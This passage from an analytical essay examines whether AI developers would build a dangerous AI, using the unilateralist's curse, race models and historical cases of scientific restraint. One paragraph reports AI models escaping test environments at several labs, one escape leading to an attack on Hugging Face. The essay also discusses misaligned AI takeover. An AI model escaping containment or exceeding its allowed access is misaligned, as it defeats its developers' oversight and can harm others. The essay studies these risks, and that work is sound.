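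Some critics think the people able to build such an AI will make much smaller errors than this suggests. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared the fear that a superintelligent system will escape as soon as it is switched on to imagining that engineers in 1960 would put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. He said that would be stupid and that AI will not happen that way.

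In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the catastrophe scenarios self-refuting because they require designers gifted enough to create an all-powerful AI yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He adds that advanced societies have become obsessed with safety, and that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

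This is partly right, because greater competence means smaller errors in the model. If the standard deviation of those errors fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten agents carried out the harmful project would fall from 82% to 21%. That is a large improvement, but 21% is still high for a project that might kill everyone.

LeCun's assurance applies only "if you realize" the danger, and the curse is about teams that don't realize it. He has also said that at worst, developers will fail to make the systems safe and so won't deploy them. One reader of *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a post about an exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky, distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that developers will see the threat and stop. The second claim depends on how much warning developers get and how reliably a company like Meta would act on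 it. I think this is a fair reading of LeCun, and it makes his position easier to test.

The comparison with aircraft has a weakness too. Pinker himself says that engineers and governments made technology safer by learning from accident statistics. They could do that because each accident left most people alive to study it. If one failure could leave no chance to recover, developers would have to learn what they need from smaller failures beforehand.

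In a 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker told Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, that giving an untested AI one vague goal and control over the planet's infrastructure was so plainly moronic that nobody needed to warn engineers against it. Russell replied that the fault lies in the standard way of designing AI, in which engineers specify an objective and build a machine to pursue it. He said that adding more objectives does not help unless together they capture everything people care about, even in situations nobody has imagined. He compared himself to a nuclear engineer pointing out a failure mode in a reactor design that all his colleagues use. If he is right, skill in the standard method offers little protection, because even the most skilled teams would make the same error.

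Leading experts also reach opposite conclusions about the danger of AI, so some of the most competent people in the field are making a large mistake. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award for pioneering work in AI. By June 2023 Bengio and Hinton had voiced regret about their life's work and fear of its misuse, while LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". According to *Book Review* (2020), Russell goes through other top AI scientists' reasons for not worrying yet in his book *Human Compatible* and finds them badly wrong.

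Testing can also be hazardous. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's developers did not notice the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that models at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped test environments. These were competent teams doing the testing that Pinker expects of them. The incidents caused no catastrophe and gave developers a warning, and Pinker and LeCun expect safety to improve through such warnings. But a test of a much more capable system could go wrong in the same way.

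### Who ends up doing the work

Even if competent people are cautious on average, the sorting that weakens vetoes inside a team can also distort a vote between teams. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents cannot carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among the agents who did develop the means is therefore biased towards going ahead.

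The effect can be large. Suppose many people consider working on a project with a true value of −1, with the same errors as before. Only the 16% who think it worthwhile join. Each recruit then takes a second, equally good look at the evidence and averages the two estimates. About 33% of the recruits still favour going ahead, compared with 8% if everyone who considered the project had taken both looks.

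If five teams each follow the judgement of one recruit, at least one team goes ahead 86% of the time, compared with 34% if the five decision-makers came from the whole population. A majority vote of the five recruits approves the project 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for five people from the population. Voting loses much of its advantage because the people who would have voted no have left.

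Departures from AI companies fit this account to some extent. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several people who left OpenAI with complaints about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superintelligent systems, said in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo had lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage such systems, and William Saunders compared the company to the Titanic. Coxon left Anthropic even though his shares were due to vest two months later.

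Not every resignation is evidence of this kind. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. It also includes two co-founders of xAI, but gives no safety-related reason for their departures. People also leave for ordinary reasons without publishing a letter. To measure the selection effect, someone would have to compare the views of people who leave, their replacements and people who never applied.

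There is also evidence against it, since many worried people evidently remain at AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations. In July 2026, according to The National, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

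The selection may instead favour people who are optimistic about their own team. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes Coxon's comparison of his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. If this one former employee's account is accurate, fear of AI doesn't keep people out of the work as long as they think their colleagues are unusually careful, and a team can overestimate how careful it is.

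### Is the curse a problem in practice?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, accepts the mathematics but questions how often it matters. He argues that societies have already developed institutions that manage the problem. Any large city could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. Countries tend to settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, which also make them share information.

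Sometimes society even benefits from overconfidence. An entrepreneur may be wrong to expect success, but the economy gains when many people try. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention where such protection is missing: when there is a small chance of enormous harm, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies. He names future AI as an example of all three.

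His drug example suggests judging other cases by asking who would catch the mistake later. A drug candidate still faces years of trials, but a secret AI project might have no outside reviewers, and its internal reviewers are likely to share the team's outlook. Armstrong similarly complains that researchers who altered flu viruses relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities.

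An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms in most areas, and cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, among others. People who defy the majority already face social pressure, lost funding and sometimes prison, and the essay argues that a principle of conformity would add to a burden that is already too heavy. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, warrant special caution, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning loners are a minor factor. In its view, people who oppose a project should point to the specific harms it would do.

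That last piece of advice is good, but the exception for weapons technology does not apply to AI, since leading experts disagree about the harms. One reader of the essay thought that acting alone had been good "until it suddenly isn't", because some new technologies could do irreversible harm to everyone. Another noted that the model applies only to agents who share an idea of the common good. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's, so her case does not count against the model. A third suggested that people should think independently and act together, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

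Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following the principle in the past would have made things better, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. In the 2013 version, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing.

They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, or that past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, in which case removing it would have done harm. Science now rewards originality, so this second explanation may no longer apply. The 2013 version also considers whether centuries of scientific risk-taking were one long bet on innovation that succeeded by luck, which would not show that the bet was wise.

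A further limitation of applying the historical test to AI is that no record of past gambles could include one that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to write it down. So the history of mavericks, though good evidence about risks a civilization can survive, is weak evidence about risks that would destroy it.

### When one agent can block something good

The curse also works in reverse. When anyone can block a project, the most pessimistic judge decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues retell the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise veto a resolution that the other members support. In the example with five agents, a beneficial project worth +1 fails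 58% of the time when anyone can block it, exactly as often as the harmful one goes ahead when anyone can act.

The principle of conformity therefore does not always lead to caution. A government that could block an AI project on its own should ask whether it is merely the most pessimistic observer, just as a team should ask whether it is the most optimistic. If most capable teams judged a dangerous AI to be safe, a vote among them would approve it.

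A single team can end universal restraint. A team that breaks a moratorium because it thinks the moratorium is mistaken is making the same kind of judgement as a team that builds alone, and should distrust that judgement for the same reason.

In the model, wrongly blocking a project worth +1 is as bad as wrongly carrying out one worth −1. With AI, blocking a beneficial project does real harm, including any deaths it would have prevented, but people can reconsider a year later, whereas they can't undo the release of an unfriendly AI that kills them. This difference is a stronger reason to tolerate vetoes over AI than any the principle of conformity gives.

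## Would a team that sees the danger build anyway if it expects others to?

A team can judge the danger correctly, wish that nobody would build such an AI, and still go ahead because it expects somebody else to. Its leaders reason that the technology is coming whatever they do, so a careful team should build it first. The unilateralist's curse requires at least one team to misjudge the project, but in this case teams that all fear the same outcome can still bring it about together.

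### When "someone else will" is a good reason

Suppose a careful team thinks its own AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its only rival's AI would have a 40% chance. The rival is certain to build, the two teams are equally likely to finish first if both compete, and whoever finishes first can stop the other. If the careful team stays out, the risk is 40%. If it competes, the risk is 30%, the average of 20% and 40%, so it should compete.

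Modest changes to these assumptions reverse the answer:

- If the rival has only a 60% chance of building, staying out carries a risk of 24% and competing 26%, since the careful team may turn out to be the only builder.
- If finishing first does not stop the other team, both AIs will eventually run, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 52%.
- If the hurry adds 15 percentage points to each team's risk, competing carries a risk of 45%.
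- If the team overrates its own care and its AI is as dangerous as the rival's, competing gains nothing.

The last of these is a worry because most teams probably think of themselves as the careful one. The expectation that others will build can also be self-fulfilling. If two teams build because each expects the other to, both predictions are correct, but perhaps neither team would have built otherwise.

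### A game for two teams

Suppose two teams each decide whether to refrain or build, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how good each outcome is for the team that is choosing.

| | The other team refrains | The other team builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 1 |

A lone builder gains power over its rival but risks a catastrophe, so it does slightly worse than if both had refrained. A lone refrainer does worst. If $q$ is the chance that the other team refrains, refraining is worth $4q$ on average and building is worth $3q + (1-q)$, so refraining is at least as good as building when $q$ is one half or more.

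Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both teams prefer mutual restraint and neither would want to break it, but a team that doubts its rival will refrain does better to build.

More rivals make that trust harder to justify. Suppose a team that refrains is left with nothing if even one rival builds. It should then refrain only if there is at least a 50% chance that *all* its rivals will. If the rivals decide independently, the team must be about 87% confident that each will refrain when there are five of them, and about 97% confident when there are twenty. A team that is 90% confident in each rival should therefore refrain if it has five rivals but build if it has twenty.

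If the lone builder's payoff rises from 3 to 5, building is worth $5q + (1-q)$, or $1 + 4q$, which is always one point more than refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both teams build and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had refrained. Trust no longer helps, because a team that was certain its rival would refrain would still build.

The two teams may disagree about the payoffs. If one team thinks that a lone builder gets 5, it will build. The other may think that a lone builder gets only 3, but if it knows what its rival thinks, it will expect the rival to build. It then gets 0 if it refrains and 1 if it builds, so it builds too. One optimistic team can therefore lead a worried team to build, even though the worried team would have refrained if its rival had.

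### Trading safety for speed

Teams can also decide how careful to be while they build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each of $n$ teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

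Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth $1-e$. The *enmity* $e$ is 0 if teams don't care who wins, and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution makes up for the whole skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if $\mu$ is 1, and for a tenth of it if $\mu$ is 10.

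Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors think this is close to real AI research, where teams know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$, but only if the team wins, so the cost is $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

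$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. With $\mu$ and the enmity $e$ both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving $e$ removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity.

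| Importance of skill ($\mu$) | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of the second team. At full enmity, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

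Extra teams increase the danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

These results are compatible with the advice to pool information as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. That advice concerns information about how dangerous a project is. In the race model, every team already knows exactly what risk it is taking and learns only how close its rivals are. Teams could share evidence of danger without revealing their progress, although the two may be hard to separate in practice.

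The model optimistically assumes that a team willing to go slowly can always be completely safe. If nobody yet knows how to build a friendly AI at any speed, ending the race would not be enough, and the teams would have to refrain from building.

### Do extra teams make a race worse?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found that larger groups are more dangerous. In their model, teams copy whatever strategy has done well. Some teams always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their rivals. Unsafe teams work $s$ times as fast (here $s$ is a speed, not a safety level), but each has a chance $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

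Take a short race for a very large prize, with unsafe teams working 1.5 times as fast. The group as a whole does better if everyone is safe whenever $p_r$ is above $1-1/s$, or 33%. But in races between two teams, unsafe behaviour spreads unless $p_r$ is above 78%. Between those two figures, competition pushes teams into conduct that leaves them all worse off. For races among $N$ teams, the upper figure becomes

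$$1-\frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{N},$$

which is 94% for five teams. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and that team then beats the safe ones to the prize. Safe teams do much better in a long race, where the income along the way matters more than the prize at the end.

The model fits setbacks that companies survive better than it fits a decisive AI, because teams in the model learn by copying successful ones, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to copy. Han and colleagues did test a version in which safe teams share the losses, though, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same.

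Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed who competes with whom in a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Unsafe development became much less common when a few teams had many rivals and most had few. A grid in which every team had four rivals made hardly any difference. They suggest that regulators could influence every team by focusing on a few. That approach would do less to prevent a catastrophe that a single unsafe team could cause.

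Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, two is the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness. Each competitor chooses how much to restrict its technology. If any of them loosens its restrictions past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone dies. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a competitor's chance of winning it.

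This is a weakest-link problem because the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. Any stricter player gains by loosening its own to match, since staying strict would not reduce the risk. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one who most wants to win.

Extra players help because they make going slightly further than everyone else less likely to win the prize. The benefit of doing so is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A player's loss from its own death does not shrink in the same way.

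In Polborn's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a small technical advantage usually decides the contest. The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. But his formula tests only whether a player would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly. With five players at 32%, a player would gain by loosening them by 5%. If players must also have nothing to gain from larger steps like this, the chance rises to 38% with five players and 34% with ten, so extra players still reduce the risk, but by much less.

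The results differ mainly because the models differ on when a careless team endangers itself. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, only the winner's precautions matter, so a team that expects to lose adds little to its own risk by being careless. In Polborn's, a player that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins. The models also differ on how much a team gains by being careless. In Armstrong's model, when capabilities are unknown, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, while in Polborn's the improvement shrinks as the number of rivals grows. In the model by Han and colleagues, the temptation to be unsafe grows with the number of teams, because one unsafe team takes a prize that all the safe teams would otherwise share.

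Polborn's assumption that the least careful player determines everyone's fate is the closest of the three to the case of a decisive AI. But his result about the number of players holds fixed how much the most reckless player wants to win, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an extreme desire to win. If going from two players to five added one who valued the prize twice as much, the chance of catastrophe in the example would rise from 42% to 54%.

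The result also describes only the best stable outcome. Complete recklessness by every team is always stable, because once the others have dropped all restrictions, a team that keeps its own lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that players in weakest-link problems would naturally settle on the best outcome, but that seems optimistic for rivals who work in secret.

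### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every kind of thinking. The paper starts from the racers' own view of the payoffs and revises it three times.

| | Both refrain from racing | Lone racer | Lone refrainer | Both race |
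|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision reflects five kinds of catastrophe. A misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could take over, or a small group could misuse an obedient one. States that feared losing the race might start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions could make societies collapse, and people might gradually hand over power until they could not take it back. Making AI do what its makers intend would directly remove only the first danger. A lone racer would face several of the others too, so leaving its payoff at 4 makes racing look better than it would be.

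The second revision lowers the value of winning. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and larger leads are hard to keep. Spies can steal a trained model, competitors can train their own systems on its answers, and a state that feared defeat might sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. If AI starts improving itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its system.

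At this point, racing still does as well as refraining if the rival refrains and better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is no longer the dominant strategy. Only their last revision turns the situation into a stag hunt, in which refraining is worthwhile if the rival is at least one-third likely to refrain. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is achievable and brings large benefits, such as joint work on safety and a lower risk of war. They intend the numbers only as a ranking and do not estimate how likely such cooperation is.

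They also say rivals will not necessarily race. Writing in 2025, they saw no real race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models. A country that started racing could convince its rival that it must race too.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) objects to the assumption that coordination always means resisting temptation. Almost everyone avoids eating sand without needing a treaty, because they recognise that it would be bad for them. If an AI would probably destroy its makers, people have no strong economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. Grace also objects to dismissing a measure as worthless because it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. A delay of a few years has some value even if a determined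 team eventually goes ahead.

The fact that people are racing doesn't show that they benefit from it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether each horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull in horses is a poor reason to pull in the biggest one.

No team gains by building first if the AI would be unfriendly whoever built it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is true of present methods. It says that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," and that developers cannot make it want what they intend.

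A team doesn't have to be so pessimistic for this to change its choice. Take the game in which a lone builder gets 5, and suppose there is some chance that nobody could control the AI, in which case everyone gets −10 no matter who built it. If the rival refrains, refraining becomes the better choice once that chance passes about 7%. At 10%, a team should refrain if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will too, and at 20% it needs only 29% confidence.

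The danger matters less to a team's decision if its rival is certain to build. Building is then still slightly better whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 100%, because staying out wouldn't prevent a catastrophe, and building could win the team a prize if none happens. This assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If competition makes both teams careless, a team can do better by staying out even when it is sure its rival will build.

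### The racers' reply

Racers say this last case describes the actual situation. A 2023 article in Time summarises their worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, might control the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. They also quote the United States government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" for the country and its allies to win the race.

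Some teams racing to build AI also argue that speed can help safety. Researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them, and those systems could do some of the research. AI that works well could also cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it harms people it would have helped.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a developer moving twice as fast has half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when its system fails. Laws and public institutions adapt slowly however capable the AI is.

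They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic and think deterrence or an agreement could change the opponent's mind. They therefore leave the strongest argument for racing unanswered, but it applies only to a team with very good evidence that its rival can't be dissuaded.

Even then, a careful leader is safer than a careless one only if it has a lead and uses that lead to slow down. In the race model, when all capabilities are known and enmity is full, a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions, even if it would prefer to take more. A team that races now to be careful later is therefore betting that its rival will be far behind when the most dangerous work begins.

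## Have scientists refrained from dangerous work before?

Scientists have several times asked one another to hold back from work they thought dangerous, and these cases can be used to check the belief that somebody will always go ahead. Some of the requests succeeded for months or years, and others failed because a single laboratory did not comply. In each case it matters how many groups could do the work, who asked for restraint, who ignored the request and how much harm one breach could do.

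### Uranium secrets

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. By early 1939 physicists knew that uranium atoms could split, but not whether they released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Only two groups were doing the experiment that could answer this, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris.

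When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi eventually accepted the majority's wishes, and the Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers.

Szilard handled his approach to Joliot-Curie's group in Paris badly. In his first letter, in February, he warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and suggested that perhaps nothing on the subject should be published. But he made no firm request, and said he would cable if anyone agreed on definite steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own uranium work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases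 neutrons. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled a full proposal. Laboratories would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, the journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and so did a group in Washington that had done related experiments.

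Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep the pact. It was unprecedented and, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American press report had also wrongly implied that scientists in Washington had announced his result.

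In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Columbia then published too. One group's refusal was enough to end the secrecy, although Weart thinks the plan very nearly succeeded.

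A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked. In 1940 Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that it wasn't, and committed themselves to a rare alternative that they never got enough of. In June 1940, after a revealing paper from Berkeley drew protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on nuclear fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government involvement.

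Breit had several advantages over Szilard. France was collapsing, so the danger looked real to people who had dismissed it a year earlier. He needed a few editors to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, which protected their claims to have been first.

Neither attempt involved asking anyone to stop the research. Szilard and Albert Einstein even prompted the American government to set up a committee to support it. The physicists were trying to keep a weapon from a particular enemy, which is much easier to reconcile with ambition than giving up the weapon.

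### Genes, viruses and babies

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might infect people. Dozens of laboratories had the skills to do these experiments or could soon have acquired them, yet there is no known breach of the pause. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. According to ORF Middle East, the meeting contributed to American government rules for such research and to the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

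Scientists complied less fully once the work resumed. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco admitted that, in a race to clone the insulin gene, they had used genetic material the government had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results, and no harm followed.

*Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), an essay comparing Asilomar with a more recent case, credits the meeting with decades of research "without incident". But very many laboratories have since used the methods discussed there, and some must have been careless. The lack of disasters is therefore better evidence that the original fears were exaggerated than that everyone behaved well.

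The flu researchers who paused in 2012 had already done the most controversial experiments. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave important details out of the two teams' papers. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. Nobody is known to have broken it. But the board changed its mind about publication, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

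A single breach could have started a pandemic if a virus that spread easily between people had escaped. The danger existed before anyone asked for restraint, because two teams had decided for themselves that the experiments were worth doing.

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The technique was cheap and widely available. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and some had advised him against them, but none had stopped him.

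He Jiankui lost his university post, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The breach put a few children at risk but endangered no one else, and no rush of imitators followed in the next few years. A norm can evidently survive one violation if the society that holds it survives. It also helped that He wanted recognition and so announced what he had done.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Unlike these scientists, who all meant well, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the apocalypse, so no appeal to conscience would have restrained it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme, drawing on interviews with members conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its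 biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

The cult released what it believed were biological weapons several times in the early 1990s and apparently harmed nobody. But its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). The attack was terrible, but the harm it did was very far from apocalyptic.

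Bleek concludes that bioterrorism is harder than people often think, because it depends on practical skills that scientists learn by doing the work. The cult seems to have failed at the first major step and would probably have failed at the later ones too. He also blames the cult's incompetence, and warns that a later group may be more competent. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several American public figures and political scientists had predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

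The Aum case gives less reason to expect that colleagues or outsiders would stop a malicious project. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members helped in the weapons facilities, but they probably often didn't know what the facilities were for, so they had no chance to object. Each crime made it harder for members of the inner circle to leave, and the cult had killed a follower who tried. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but the police did not test the samples they took until after the underground attack.

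Aum's incompetence protected people from its biological weapons because such a weapon has to work before it can kill. Incompetence offers less protection against an unfriendly AI, which must be very capable but may be dangerous because its makers failed to make it do what they want. Aum's record is good evidence that malicious teams struggle with difficult technology, but it provides little evidence about skilled teams that are mistaken.

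### Mirror life

The most recent call for restraint came before anyone could do the work. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. They concluded that nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they were safe, and recommended that funders refuse to support attempts.

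Most of the 38 scientists who signed had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. These researchers gave up a goal because they had come to fear the result, unlike Joliot-Curie, who had been asked to give up an advantage because other people were afraid. They also had less to lose than he did. They expected the benefits of mirror bacteria to be small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means, and they thought the ability to create the bacteria was at least a decade away.

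The scientists think that a single breach could cause irreversible harm. Even a carefully weakened mirror bacterium would not be secure, because somebody else could later remove its safeguards or repeat the method without them. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, which warns that containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. RAND suggests that someone might go ahead because they rejected the warnings, thought they could control the risks or wanted a weapon. A team acting for either of the first two reasons would be mistaken.

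These fears remain uncertain because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. British scientific advisers cited in KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* said that a mirror structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

Nobody is known to have defied the call. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to create mirror bacteria. According to the RAND summary, some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, but that may be a distant hope, or they may have since dropped it.

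Turning the call into a rule has been slower:

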